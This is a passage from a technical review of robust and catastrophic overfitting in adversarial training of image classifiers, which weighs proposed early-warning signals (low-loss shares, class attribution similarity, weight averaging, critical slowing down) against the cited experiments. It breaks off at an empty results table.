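| PGD-10 | 52.33% | 45.16% | 48.02% | 42.70% |
| Skipping low-loss images | 55.48% | 52.52% | 42.87% | 32.90% |
| RandAugment on all images | 52.73% | 47.84% | 48.39% | 44.27% |
| RandAugment, with repeats on low-loss images | 52.83% | 50.39% | 48.41% | 46.62% |

Under AutoAttack, skipping the low-loss images increases the drop in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints from about five points to ten, although under PGD-20 it seems to remove more than half of the drop. The two attacks differ by almost 20 points at the last checkpoint, which suggests gradient masking, so most of the gain under PGD-20 may not be real.

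Lin and colleagues suggest that the skipped images contained useful information. This is likely because their threshold was a clean loss of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of only 22% for the correct class. A network with 80% clean accuracy gives the correct class a higher probability than that on most images, so at any moment the method was probably skipping most of the training set. For single-step training on CIFAR-100, the threshold was 4.6, which is almost exactly the loss from guessing at random among 100 classes.

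Repeating the transformations gives better evidence, because the images stay in training. Accuracy under AutoAttack declined by 1.8 points with repeated transformations, compared with 4.1 points when RandAugment was used once on every image. Making well-fitted examples harder seems to reduce robust overfitting, but that doesn't single out examples that the network memorised suddenly.

### Is it the image or the perturbation?

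Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, compared the losses on attacked examples in runs that overfit and runs that did not. Weak attacks, which didn't lead to overfitting, produced mainly low-loss examples, while strong attacks produced a wider spread of losses. Training without the low-loss examples eliminated robust overfitting, but training without the high-loss examples still led to substantial overfitting. They attribute the overfitting mainly to examples that started with a high loss and later became easy because the attack on them was no longer strong enough.

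In *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the role of the image from that of the perturbation. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and intervened at epoch 100, just before robust overfitting began. Removing low-loss attacked examples, defined as those with a loss below 1.7 (a probability above 18% for the correct class), greatly reduced the overfitting, but removing only their perturbations and training on the clean versions did not.

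They conclude that the images themselves induce robust overfitting. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the second group did ordinary training on clean images for part of its data, and ordinary training produces networks with almost no resistance to attacks. That could partly explain the continued decline.

In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues (2023) kept the low-loss images but varied the strength of the attack on them from 0/255 to 24/255. Stronger attacks led to milder overfitting, with almost none under the PGD evaluation from about 16/255 upwards. Low-loss images alone are therefore not enough to cause severe overfitting. The benefit was smaller under AutoAttack. In the main comparison, accuracy fell from 48.09% to 42.01% with ordinary PGD training, and from 49.37% to 45.97% with stronger attacks on low-loss images.

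Yu and colleagues attribute their results to a cycle. The network is already more robust on training images than on test images before overfitting begins. The attack adapts to the network, so this gap makes it perturb the two sets differently, and it may suppress useful features in the training images. The network then gets worse on test images, which widens the gap and makes the perturbations differ even more.

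They imitated this process between epochs 50 and 100 by shifting the clean training images in the opposite direction to the attack before generating the usual perturbations. Robust test accuracy fell, and fell further with larger shifts. When they increased the shift gradually, the accuracy curve resembled robust overfitting. This shows that a mismatch between training and test perturbations can cause such a decline, but not that the mismatch in normal training is large enough to cause it.

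*On robust overfitting* perturbs the data using several checkpoints from an adversarial training run, then trains a new network on each perturbed dataset with ordinary training. As robust overfitting sets in, data perturbed using later checkpoints produces networks that generalise worse. This method measures a change in the perturbed data directly, but it is impractical for monitoring because each measurement requires training another network.

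The share of low-loss examples in each batch would take much less computation to track as a warning signal. Yu and colleagues capped this share at levels from 100% down to 20% by transforming images until enough of them became harder, and lower caps led to milder overfitting. However, they used the cap to change training, not to test whether the share predicts the peak of robust accuracy.

### The drop in the learning rate

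In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain why memorisation begins when the learning rate drops. They describe adversarial training as a contest between the weight updates and the attack. At a high learning rate, the updates are too coarse to fit every perturbation, and robust accuracy levels off. A lower rate allows finer adjustments around individual examples, which the attack can no longer counter.

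They tested this by changing when the drop occurred. Overfitting followed the drop whenever it came, and a network trained without a drop showed no robust overfitting by the end of training. They also varied the size of the drop at epoch 100 from a factor of 1 (no drop) to a factor of 20, and larger drops led to more severe overfitting.

These experiments are strong evidence that the drop causes robust overfitting in this setup, although Rice and colleagues' results with gentler schedules show that the drop needn't be sudden.

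To look for memorisation, Wang and colleagues saved the adversarially perturbed training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Checkpoints trained without a drop in the learning rate classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. Those trained with a drop classified most of them correctly, but the improvement did not carry over to robust accuracy on test images.

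A developer could monitor accuracy on such saved images with a single forward pass per image. Accuracy could also rise without overfitting, because a network that is still becoming more robust should correct some of its old mistakes. Comparing accuracy on saved training images and saved held-out images would help distinguish the two cases. Wang and colleagues tested their saved images from epoch 150 onwards and don't report whether accuracy on them starts to rise before robust test accuracy peaks.

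### How memorisation could create new mistakes

Wang and colleagues also propose a mechanism by which fitting the training images makes the network less robust on other images. It involves non-robust features, which are patterns that help identify a class in clean images but that an attacker can easily alter. Suppose an attack adds dog-like patterns to an image of a cat so that the network classifies it as a dog. After the learning rate drops, the network memorises the correct label and so learns to associate those patterns with cats. An attacker can then make the network misclassify a real dog as a cat by adding more of the same patterns.

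This predicts that if the model often mistook cats for dogs in training images before the drop, it should mistake dogs for cats more often in test images after it. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between these two kinds of mistake rose steadily after the drop and stayed close to zero without one.

The confusion matrix A under attack, where A_ij is the share of images from class i that the network assigns to class j, also became more symmetric. One can measure its asymmetry as the distance between A and its transpose, which swaps the two classes in every pair. A falling distance is a more specific sign of the proposed mechanism than falling accuracy. But measuring it on test or held-out images requires attacking them, which already gives robust accuracy. The reported change also comes after the learning rate drops, when overfitting is under way.

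### Features shared between classes

The network may also stop using features that helped it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, by Wei, Guo and Wang, studies features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help distinguish cars and trucks from the animals, but not from each other.

The definition uses the network's final layer, which multiplies each feature g_k(x) by a weight W_ik and adds the results to get the score for class i. The contributions form an attribution vector:

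$$A_i(x) = \big(g_1(x)W_{i1},\ \ldots,\ g_n(x)W_{in}\big)$$

Wei and colleagues attack the test images, average the attribution vectors within each class, and take the cosine between the averages for every pair of classes. The class attribution similarity, or CAS, is the sum of the positive values:

$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max\big(\cos(A_i, A_j),\ 0\big)$$

Suppose the contributions of wheels, a low roof and a cargo bed are (2, 1, 0) for cars and (2, 0, 1) for trucks. The cosine between the two vectors is 4/5, or 0.8. If the network comes to rely on features specific to each class, and the vectors become (0.5, 2, 0) and (0.5, 0, 2), the cosine falls to about 0.06. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so CAS can't exceed 90.

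In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108. CAS rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end. Of the epochs for which Wei and colleagues plotted class similarities, epoch 110 had the greatest overlap. On this evidence, CAS is a coincident signal that peaks at about the same time as robust accuracy.

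They argue that features shared between classes help lower the loss while it is high, but later keep it from falling further. In an image of a car, a wheel raises the score for trucks as well as cars, and the one-hot label penalises any probability given to trucks. The network can lower its training loss by relying less on wheels, but it then loses information that would help it classify new images.

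CAS also fell between the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under an ℓ2 bound, and in a vision transformer. In single-step training, it fell to 2.1 after a catastrophic collapse. Wei and colleagues report only three stages of that run, so their results don't show whether CAS began to fall before PGD accuracy did.

### How the bound changes the use of shared features

At ε = 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, shared features were about as prominent at the last checkpoint as at the best. The difference grew as the bound increased to 8/255, then shrank again at larger bounds:

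| Training bound | CAS at epoch 10 | CAS at best checkpoint | CAS at last checkpoint | Fall in robust accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Wei and colleagues argue that networks trained at very large bounds learn fewer shared features, so they have fewer to lose. The table shows that developers can't rely on a fixed threshold. A value of 17 would be normal at the best checkpoint for 16/255, but at 8/255 it could mean that training has barely started or that the network is well past its peak. The fall from a run's own highest value would be more informative.

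A simplified model shows why the bound matters. It has three classes, one feature exclusive to each class and one shared by each pair. Every feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ in the classes where it appears, and is zero elsewhere. The classifier gives weight w₁ to exclusive features and w₂ to shared ones. With a penalty of strength λ on large weights, the average loss under attack is

$$(2\epsilon-\mu)\,w_1 + \Big(2\epsilon-\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big)w_2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

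The extra term σ/√π arises because two rival classes each share a different feature with the correct class. The stronger rival is the one whose shared feature happens to be larger, and the larger of two such values is on average σ/√π above the mean. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$w_1 = \frac{\mu-2\epsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\mu-2\epsilon-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\Big)$$

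With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a bound of 0.1 gives w₁ = 0.80 and w₂ = 0.52. At a bound of 0.4, w₁ is still 0.20 but w₂ is zero. Wei and colleagues prove that increasing w₂ up to w₁ makes the classifier more likely to rank the correct class above any given incorrect class under attack, so a classifier trained to minimise this loss uses the shared features too little. They also prove that softer labels let the classifier keep shared features at larger bounds.

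The model explains why a network might neglect shared features, but not why it would learn them and then lose them. If training follows the gradient of this loss from small weights, w₂ moves steadily towards its final value and never rises and then falls. The only evidence for such a rise and fall comes from the experiments.

With knowledge distillation, where a teacher network supplies softer labels, CAS and the pattern of shared features changed little between the best and last checkpoints. Distillation changes the labels and much else about training, so this doesn't show that preserving shared features protects robustness. A more direct test would preserve the shared features without changing the labels.

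### Where the explanations conflict

The most obvious disagreement is about which examples cause robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues attribute it to hard examples, but Yu and colleagues (2022) found that removing high-loss examples didn't prevent it. The accounts are compatible if an example is hard early in training and has a low loss once the network has memorised it. Lin and colleagues' result for newly confident examples in ordinary training also suggests this.

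The Co-teaching result is harder to reconcile because the method normally treats low-loss examples as clean and discards high-loss ones, yet it cut the decline in robustness from 5.9 points to 1.1. Co-teaching also trains two networks together, so the benefit may not come from discarding examples. A fairer test would sort the examples by their loss before the learning rate drops, remove one group at a time, and replace it with an equal number of other images.

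The accounts also differ on whether the attack is too weak or is itself harmful. Yu and colleagues (2023) argue that perturbations suppress useful features, yet their stronger attacks on low-loss images reduced overfitting. That result fits better with Wang and colleagues' view that the attack becomes too weak relative to the network.

Under the label explanation alone, overfitting should keep getting worse as the perturbation bound grows, because larger perturbations make one-hot labels less appropriate. But Wang and colleagues found that it peaked at a bound of about 10/255 and then declined. The label explanation can account for this only if networks also become less able to memorise the examples at very large bounds. Wang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2023) and Wei and colleagues all offer explanations for the decline, so this pattern doesn't help choose between them.

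Softer labels and changes to the learning rate may act on different parts of the same process. The labels determine what the network has to memorise to reach a low loss, and it can memorise this only at some learning rates. Wang and colleagues' experiments with the learning rate schedule are the clearest evidence about timing, because changing that one setting shifted the onset of robust overfitting.

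### Causes that nobody has tested as forecasts

None of these studies reports a lead time, missed-warning rate or false-alarm rate for the quantity it proposes. They show that changing the labels, the examples or the schedule can affect how much a network overfits, but they don't show that any of the proposed quantities changes early enough to give a warning.

The drop in the learning rate comes first, but it is a poor warning sign, partly because the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10 usually comes after it. Dong and colleagues' runs with temporal ensembling had the same drops but lost only about one point of robustness, so using the drop as a warning would have flagged these nearly healthy runs too.

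CAS may be worth testing as a way to confirm a decline in robust accuracy sooner. At ε = 8/255, CAS fell by 65% from its peak, while robust accuracy fell by only 11% in relative terms. If CAS varies little from epoch to epoch, its decline might be distinguishable from noise earlier. Wei and colleagues don't report that variation, and calculating CAS on held-out images requires attacking them, so it would save no computation.

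The share of low-loss training examples is the indicator that takes the least computation, and a gradual learning-rate schedule would test it best. With a sudden drop, the share and robust accuracy both change within a few epochs, so their order may reflect only how quickly each responds to the new learning rate. An experiment could repeat the gradual schedule with several seeds at perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 8/255. If the share rises just as sharply in the 2/255 runs, where there is little overfitting, it measures how well the network fits its training data and gives no warning of lost robustness.

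## Weight drift, rising variance and slower recovery

Gradients, losses and features change during training because the weights change, so the weights might give the earliest warning. A developer could compare the weights with their recent average, or check whether an existing signal has begun to fluctuate more and recover more slowly. Most of the evidence on both ideas comes from Pan's experiments on catastrophic overfitting.

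### One collapse, saved every 100 batches

For the collapsing FGSM run with checkpoints every 100 batches, Pan trained a ResNet-18 and saved two sets of weights each time. One was the current weights w, and the other was a running average w̄, which every batch updated by

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

Between two checkpoints, the current network's accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy against PGD-10 stayed at 44–46%. According to Pan, clean accuracy rose because the FGSM step hardly affects a collapsed network, so the network is in effect training on clean images.

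Repeating this comparison requires recomputing the means and variances that batch normalisation uses to rescale a network's internal values. The stored values don't fit averaged weights, and the averaged network did no better than guessing when it used them. Pan recomputed them on 4,096 training images before each test. Without this step, a monitor would falsely show that the averaged network had collapsed.

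### Why the average collapses later

Pan concludes that the average does not accumulate the drift that ruins the current weights. Over such a short window, though, a simple delay explains the result equally well. If the weights jumped to a new position and stayed there, the average would move towards it at this rate:

| Batches after the jump | Epochs | Share of the distance covered by the average |
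|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 5% |
| 383 | 1 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 5.2 | 63% |
| 4,000 | 10.4 | 86% |

After 100 batches the average has hardly moved, so it would probably still be robust whatever had caused the collapse.

In longer records, the weight average often collapses too, but later than the current weights. Pan examined the epoch-by-epoch curves released with the benchmark by Pan and Yao. In 4 of the 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the average collapsed 6–24 epochs after the current weights. In all 9 CIFAR-100 runs whose data Pan could recover, it collapsed 1–29 epochs after them. In the other 7 CIFAR-10 runs, the average stayed robust to the end of training. A delay of about five epochs can't easily explain this unless the current weights recovered or collapsed very late.

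A collapse of the averaged model is therefore a lagging signal. A developer who tests only that model, because it is the one to be released, may learn of the problem many epochs after it began.

### A path that is flat for the training loss

To find out why training doesn't reverse the collapse, Pan measured what happens between the two sets of weights. For 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, he moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights:

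$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha(w - \bar{w})$$

The network has the averaged weights at α = 0 and the current weights at α = 1. Pan generated new attacks at each point along the line. The training loss under FGSM changed by at most 7.5% on every path. On the paths from after the collapse, accuracy against PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its starting value, with a sharp bend at α between about 0.6 and 0.8. No barrier of high loss separated the robust network from the collapsed one, and the collapsed network's training loss was no better.

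Pan calls such a direction blind. If L is the training loss and R is accuracy against PGD-10, a direction v is blind when

$$|L(w+\alpha v)-L(w)| \le a\,\alpha \quad \text{and} \quad |R(w+\alpha v)-R(w)| \ge b\,\alpha,$$

with b much larger than a. Measuring both changes as a percentage of their usual level, Pan puts the ratio of b to a at roughly ten.

That ratio depends on the choice of scale. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which under the usual definition gives the correct class a target probability of 0.64 and each of the nine others 0.04. The lowest possible loss is then about 1.44, while a network that guesses has a loss of 2.30. If the loss is 1.9, a 7.5% change is 0.14, about a sixth of that range. Measured against that range, the ratio is between four and five. Robustness still changes much more than the training loss, but the path is less flat than it looks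 in percentages.

### Three claims about the drift

Pan draws three informal propositions from these measurements. The first is that training exerts almost no force on the weights along a blind direction. The expected movement per update is the learning rate times the slope of the loss, so where the slope is near zero, the weights drift with the random variation between batches.

The flat path is only indirect evidence for this, because Pan did not report the gradient along it. He recomputed the attack at every point, but each weight update treats the attacked images as fixed. An update can lower the loss on the current attacked images, and the next attack can raise it again. The loss would then look flat along the path even if training had pushed the weights steadily in that direction.

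Even a small, steady push can matter over many batches. Suppose each batch moves the weights by 0.1 in the same direction and by a random amount of typical size 1. After 100 batches, the steady push and the random movement have each contributed about 10. After 400, the push has contributed 40 and the random movement only about 20.

The second proposition is that averaging the weights suppresses the drift. Pan argues that if the drift has no persistent bias, the squared displacement of the weights grows in proportion to the number of batches T, while that of their running average shrinks in proportion to 1/T. These results need different assumptions. The average's squared displacement shrinks as 1/T only if the weights keep returning to the same place, but squared displacement that grows with T describes a random walk, in which the weights have no tendency to return.

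In a random walk, the running average moves away too. A step taken at batch k affects only the later positions, so it enters the average with a weight of (T − k)/T. If the typical step has size σ, adding up the squares gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \sigma^2\Big(\frac{T-k}{T}\Big)^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^2 T}{3}$$

The current weights have a squared displacement of σ²T from the start. Averaging reduces this drift, so the averaged weights are typically about 58% as far from the start.

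Pan also says that the assumption of no bias fails for plain FGSM training, the setup in which he measured the paths. The drift there has a persistent direction and moves the average with it. He expects the assumption to hold for his own method, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, but he infers this from the average staying robust, not from measuring the drift.

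The third proposition is that replacing the weights with their average restores robustness while hardly changing the training loss. The endpoints of the measured paths support this for the period around the collapse, but the proposition concerns how to respond to a warning rather than how to obtain one.

Pan's example of a blind direction is a change to the last layer that increases the score of the predicted class without changing any prediction on clean images. With two classes and ordinary cross-entropy, the loss gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the correct class's lead in score. This factor is 0.12 at a lead of 2 and 0.00005 at a lead of 10, so the loss becomes nearly flat and a short attack can stall. Pan offers this as a sketch, and it fits his runs poorly because, with label smoothing of 0.4, the loss is lowest when the correct class leads each of the others by about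 2.8 and rises beyond that.

### Distance from the average as a warning

The sharp bend in robustness at α ≈ 0.6–0.8 suggests that the weights could move some way along a blind direction before accuracy falls. The distance between the weights and their average might therefore grow before the collapse. Pan doesn't report how this distance changed over time.

The distance between the weights and their average will probably give false alarms. If the weights move at a steady speed, the average sits roughly where they were 2,000 batches earlier, so the distance measures how fast they have been moving lately. That speed depends on the learning rate and is large in healthy training too.

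Monitoring only some of the layers would probably not help, because the damage is spread through the network. Pan compared the weights before and after one collapse and found that eight tensors (blocks of weights), all convolutions in the last two of the network's four stages, accounted for 58% of the squared change. But the eight main convolutions in those stages contain about 92% of the weights in a standard ResNet-18, so if these are the same eight, they changed less than their size would predict. When Pan restored the 20% of tensors that had changed most, accuracy against PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Restoring a random selection of the same size lowered it to 1.0%.

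Pan tested a signal based on the network's outputs. Every eight batches, he measured the KL divergence between the averaged network's and the current network's predictions on attacked images, and pulled the weights towards the average only if the divergence exceeded a threshold. In one of five runs with his own training method, the network lost robustness slowly while the divergence stayed below the threshold, and it finished with 7.1% accuracy under AutoAttack.

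Elsewhere in the paper, Pan describes the signal as the divergence between predictions on clean and attacked images. Both versions probably have the same weakness, because the attacked images come from the single-step training attack, which barely changes the outputs of a collapsed network. The training method also penalises this divergence, so it tends to keep the second version small. The batch-by-batch comparison in *SORA* supports this, since the divergence between clean and attacked outputs changed only after FGSM and PGD accuracy had separated.

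The four runs that stayed robust are weak evidence that the signal worked, because two of the four runs that Pan trained with no safeguard also stayed robust. If half of all runs stay robust without a safeguard, at least four out of five would do so by chance about 19% of the time.

### Which images fail first

Images fail at different times, even though the fall in accuracy looks like a single event. Pan tested the saved checkpoints on 1,000 validation images, starting PGD-10 from the same random point each time. He dated an image's failure to the first of three consecutive checkpoints at which the attack succeeded. By this measure, 16% of the initially robust images, the early group mentioned above, failed at least 100 batches before the median.

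The margin here is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score on the clean image. At the start of the period, the median margin was 1.02 for the early group and 1.62 for the rest. The rank correlation between margin and order of failure had a magnitude of 0.54 in this network and 0.58 in a second network, which Pan trained independently. The orders of failure in the two networks had a correlation of 0.48, so the order depends partly on the images and not only on the particular training run.

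Early failures may also occur in healthy training, because the weights keep changing and images near a decision boundary are the most likely to cross it. If about 440 of the 1,000 images were robust at first, the early group contains about 70, or seven points of accuracy. Other images can become robust and offset part of that loss. Pan gives no count of such failures over a healthy period of the same length, so we can't tell how many of the 70 were part of the collapse.

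Even so, monitoring the small-margin images separately gave no earlier warning, possibly because the gradients change for all images at about the same time and a smaller change is enough to make the network misclassify images with small margins.

These results fit *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, which found that training examples with large input gradients are more likely to cause catastrophic overfitting. A small margin leaves more probability on the wrong classes, which makes the gradient larger. In a two-class network with the same slope everywhere, a margin of 1.02 gives a gradient 1.6 times as large as a margin of 1.62. The images that fail first may therefore be of the same kind as those that help cause the collapse, though Pan measured failures only on held-out images.

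A collapse also changes which images are hard. Pan compared 16 healthy models on 500 validation images and found that mostly the same images survived AutoAttack, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. For a collapsed network, the correlation was only 0.39. Pan tested only finished models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ranking starts to change before accuracy does.

### Critical slowing down

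Researchers who study lakes, climate and other complex systems have long looked for warnings in how a system fluctuates. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a bifurcation. A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in conditions makes a stable state disappear or lose its stability.

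Their simplest example is a quantity x that changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c\,(x-a)(x-b), \qquad c > 0,\ b > a$$

The state x = a is stable and x = b is unstable. Close to a, a small disturbance dies away at the rate c(b − a). With c fixed, reducing the gap b − a from 2 to 0.2 makes recovery take ten times as long, and the rate falls to zero when the gap closes.

In a system that random disturbances keep pushing about, slower recovery has two visible effects. Successive readings become more alike, which raises the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the next. Disturbances also pile up before the earlier ones have faded, which raises the variance. A first-order autoregressive model describes both effects. If y is the distance from the stable state, s the size of the noise and e a random number with variance 1, then

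$$y_{t+1} = \varphi\,y_t + s\,e_t$$

Here φ is the share of a disturbance that remains at the next reading, and it equals the lag-1 autocorrelation. When the variance V is steady, it must satisfy V = φ²V + s², so

$$V = \frac{s^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

As φ approaches 1, the variance grows without limit.

### Testing for it in training runs

Pan looked for rising variance and slower recovery in the epoch-by-epoch curves of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, but found a warning in only 3. For two runs, he also had batch-level measurements of the cosine between the FGSM and PGD attack directions. In both, over the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, the variance of this cosine rose by a factor of 150–280, and its lag-1 autocorrelation rose from 0.69–0.73 to 0.88. He describes these increases as the pattern of critical slowing down.

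The poor result at epoch level was to be expected. If Pan took the cosine readings 50 batches apart, as in his plot of the decline, the autocorrelation at a lag of one epoch (383 batches) would be about 0.07 at the start and 0.38 at the end. There are only about 20 epochs before the collapse, so even an autocorrelation computed from all of them has a standard error of about 0.2. The released curves also record accuracy rather than the cosine, and accuracy may not have been fluctuating more.

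At batch level, autocorrelation rose, as the theory predicts. A disturbance that at first halved in about two readings took more than five by the end. But with one reading every 50 batches, 3,000 batches give only 60 readings. If Pan compared the first half with the second, the observed rise of 0.15–0.19 would have a standard error of about 0.15. The rise appeared in two runs, which makes it more convincing but doesn't rule out chance.

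### Slower recovery can't explain the variance

The rise in variance is far too large for the autoregressive model with constant noise. As φ goes from 0.70 to 0.88, the variance should grow by a factor of

$$\frac{1-0.70^2}{1-0.88^2} = \frac{0.51}{0.2256} \approx 2.3$$

Something else would have to account for a further factor of about 65 to 125. The main candidates are noise that grew and a downward trend in the cosine:

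| Explanation | What it would take for variance to rise 150–280 times |
|---|---|
| Slower recovery alone | Autocorrelation rising from 0.70 to above 0.998 |
| Slower recovery as measured, plus growing noise | Noise 8 to 11 times as large |
| A steady fall in the cosine from 0.79 to 0.32 | Normal fluctuations with a standard deviation of about 0.01 |

The trend is the least speculative explanation, because Pan's plot shows the cosine falling over the last 200–300 batches. A quantity that falls evenly by 0.47 across a window has a variance of 0.47²/12, or 0.018, even if it doesn't fluctuate around that trend. That is 184 times the variance of a signal whose normal standard deviation is 0.01. A trend also raises the autocorrelation, because neighbouring readings on a slope are close together.

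Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) warn in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* that a drifting mean can produce spurious warnings, so they fit a smooth curve to the data and subtract it before calculating the variance and autocorrelation. Pan reports neither whether he removed the trend nor how long his windows were. If he didn't remove it, the variance mostly reflects the fall in the cosine. It would then add no lead time, and a developer could simply set an alarm on the cosine.

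However, excess variance doesn't prove that recovery stayed fast. In a simulated harvested population that Scheffer and colleagues use as an illustration, the autocorrelation rose from 0.76 to 0.90 as the population approached a real bifurcation. The constant-noise formula predicts that the variance should roughly double, but it rose by a factor of about 32 (the standard deviation went from 0.016 to 0.091). The formula assumes small fluctuations around a fixed state, and real systems depart from that as they approach the transition. Pan's figures are still five to nine times larger than those in this example.

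### Changing noise

Noise that grows during training could raise the variance without any loss of stability. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability in stock markets rose before crashes but recovery did not slow down. Growing noise can still be dangerous, because a large enough disturbance can push a system out of a stable state even if that state has not weakened.

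Rising autocorrelation doesn't prove that a system is losing stability either. Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, show that variance and autocorrelation are reliable indicators only if the disturbances are independent of one another and their statistical properties stay the same. If successive disturbances become more correlated, both indicators rise while the system remains as stable as before. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that this can happen even in purely linear systems, which have no tipping points.

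Adversarial training is unlikely to meet this condition. Pan's one-cycle schedule raises the learning rate and then lowers it, so the size of the random weight updates changes during the run. The last 3,000 batches before the collapse cover almost eight epochs of that schedule.

Pan's two explanations of the collapse are also hard to reconcile. Critical slowing down requires a weakening restoring force, as *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* explains, but Pan's first proposition is that almost no restoring force acts along the drift. A system can leave a stable region by chance without approaching a bifurcation, and *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) reports that researchers disagree about whether these statistics give any useful warning in such cases. Both explanations could be right if the cosine responds to something other than the drifting part of the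 weights, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Runs chosen because they collapsed

Both of Pan's instrumented runs ended in a collapse, which is a further problem because looking only at systems that collapsed makes variance and autocorrelation seem better at forecasting than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) considers simulated systems that collapse purely by chance. Just before the collapse, a chance movement carries the system quickly away from its stable state. If that movement fills much of the window used to calculate variance and autocorrelation, both tend to rise even though recovery never slowed.

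A fair test would calculate these indicators in every run, including the healthy ones, and count how often they rise. In a related check, Dakos and colleagues fit a simple model with no approaching transition to the data, generate 1,000 artificial series from it, and count how often a trend as strong as the observed one appears by chance.

Brock and Carpenter (2012), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, identify growing noise by estimating the size of the random disturbances separately from the overall variance. If both rise, the noise is changing, but slower recovery is the better explanation when only the variance rises. The estimates become very uncertain near the transition, so 60 readings would probably be too few.

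A more direct way to measure recovery, as Scheffer and colleagues point out, is to disturb a system slightly and time its return. This is impractical in most natural systems but possible with neural networks. A developer could copy a network during training, add a little noise to the copy's weights, train both on the same batches, and record how quickly the difference between their cosines disappears. Repeating this at intervals before a collapse, and in runs that stay healthy, would show whether recovery slows down. The test roughly doubles the training computation while it runs, so it suits research better than routine monitoring.

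### Robust overfitting

None of these studies tests critical slowing down as a warning of robust overfitting, and there is reason to doubt it would work with the usual learning-rate schedule. Scheffer and colleagues note that the statistics cannot be used to predict a shift caused by a sudden, lasting change in external conditions. A tenfold drop in the learning rate is such a change. It also makes the weight updates smaller, so the variance of many signals could fall just as overfitting begins.

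Comparing the weights with their average is also less promising when the decline is slow. In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy fell by about 0.08 points per epoch. If the average trailed the weights by five epochs, the lag would account for a difference in robust accuracy of only about 0.4 points, which is too small to detect on 1,000 images.

Averaging doesn't reliably prevent the decline either. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) compares early stopping with stochastic weight averaging, a similar method that averages weights from different points in training. On CIFAR-10, averaging gave 48.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and early stopping gave 47.43%, but on SVHN averaging gave 40.24% and early stopping 45.72%. If the weights and their average can lose robustness together, a small difference between them is not evidence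 that the network is still robust.

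## What happens when training responds to a signal

Suppose a gradient cosine reliably falls 50 batches before a network collapses. Responding to the fall will preserve robustness only if 50 batches leaves enough time to respond and the response works. Monitoring is needed only if responding to the signal works better than applying the same response on a fixed timetable.

Researchers have tried several responses, nearly all of them against catastrophic overfitting:

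| Response | What it measures | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD switching | PGD accuracy on held-out images | The attack, for a few batches |
| Weight reset | PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images | The weights |
| Adaptive Frank–Wolfe training | Distortion of the attack | The number of attack steps |
| SORA | Change in slope over the attack step | The step size |
| GradAlign and AAER | Gradient alignment or abnormal examples | The training loss |

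PGD switching and the weight reset start only after robust accuracy has fallen. The other methods adjust training continuously, without a warning to trigger them.

### Repairing a collapse after it starts

A network can regain its robustness after a collapse, so a response doesn't always need an early warning. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) trained a network for 30 epochs using FGSM with a random start, and tested it every 10 batches over the last five epochs. The network looked robust at the end of each epoch, but in between it had lost its robustness and regained it within a few batches. In another run, the network never recovered. They conclude that a random start helps mainly because it can restore a useful attack direction after a collapse.

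Random starts did not prevent collapse in longer runs. Li and colleagues planned to train for 100 epochs, dividing the learning rate by 10 at epochs 50 and 75, but all 25 runs collapsed by epoch 70.

One remedy is to check PGD accuracy on a random held-out batch every 20 batches. If accuracy has dropped by more than 10 points since the previous check, training uses PGD-10 instead of FGSM for the next 20 batches. When this rule was tested without random starts, the network collapsed several times and recovered each time, which shows that the response can work even though the signal comes after accuracy has dropped.

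The recovery appears to be real. Immediately after one collapse and recovery, the network had 40.2% accuracy under PGD-10, 39.4% under PGD-50 with ten starting points and 38.7% under FAB. All three attacks use gradients, so a test with Square, which doesn't, would have been useful.

The table gives average results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 over five runs, using the same PGD-50 test:

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time |
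|---|---|---|
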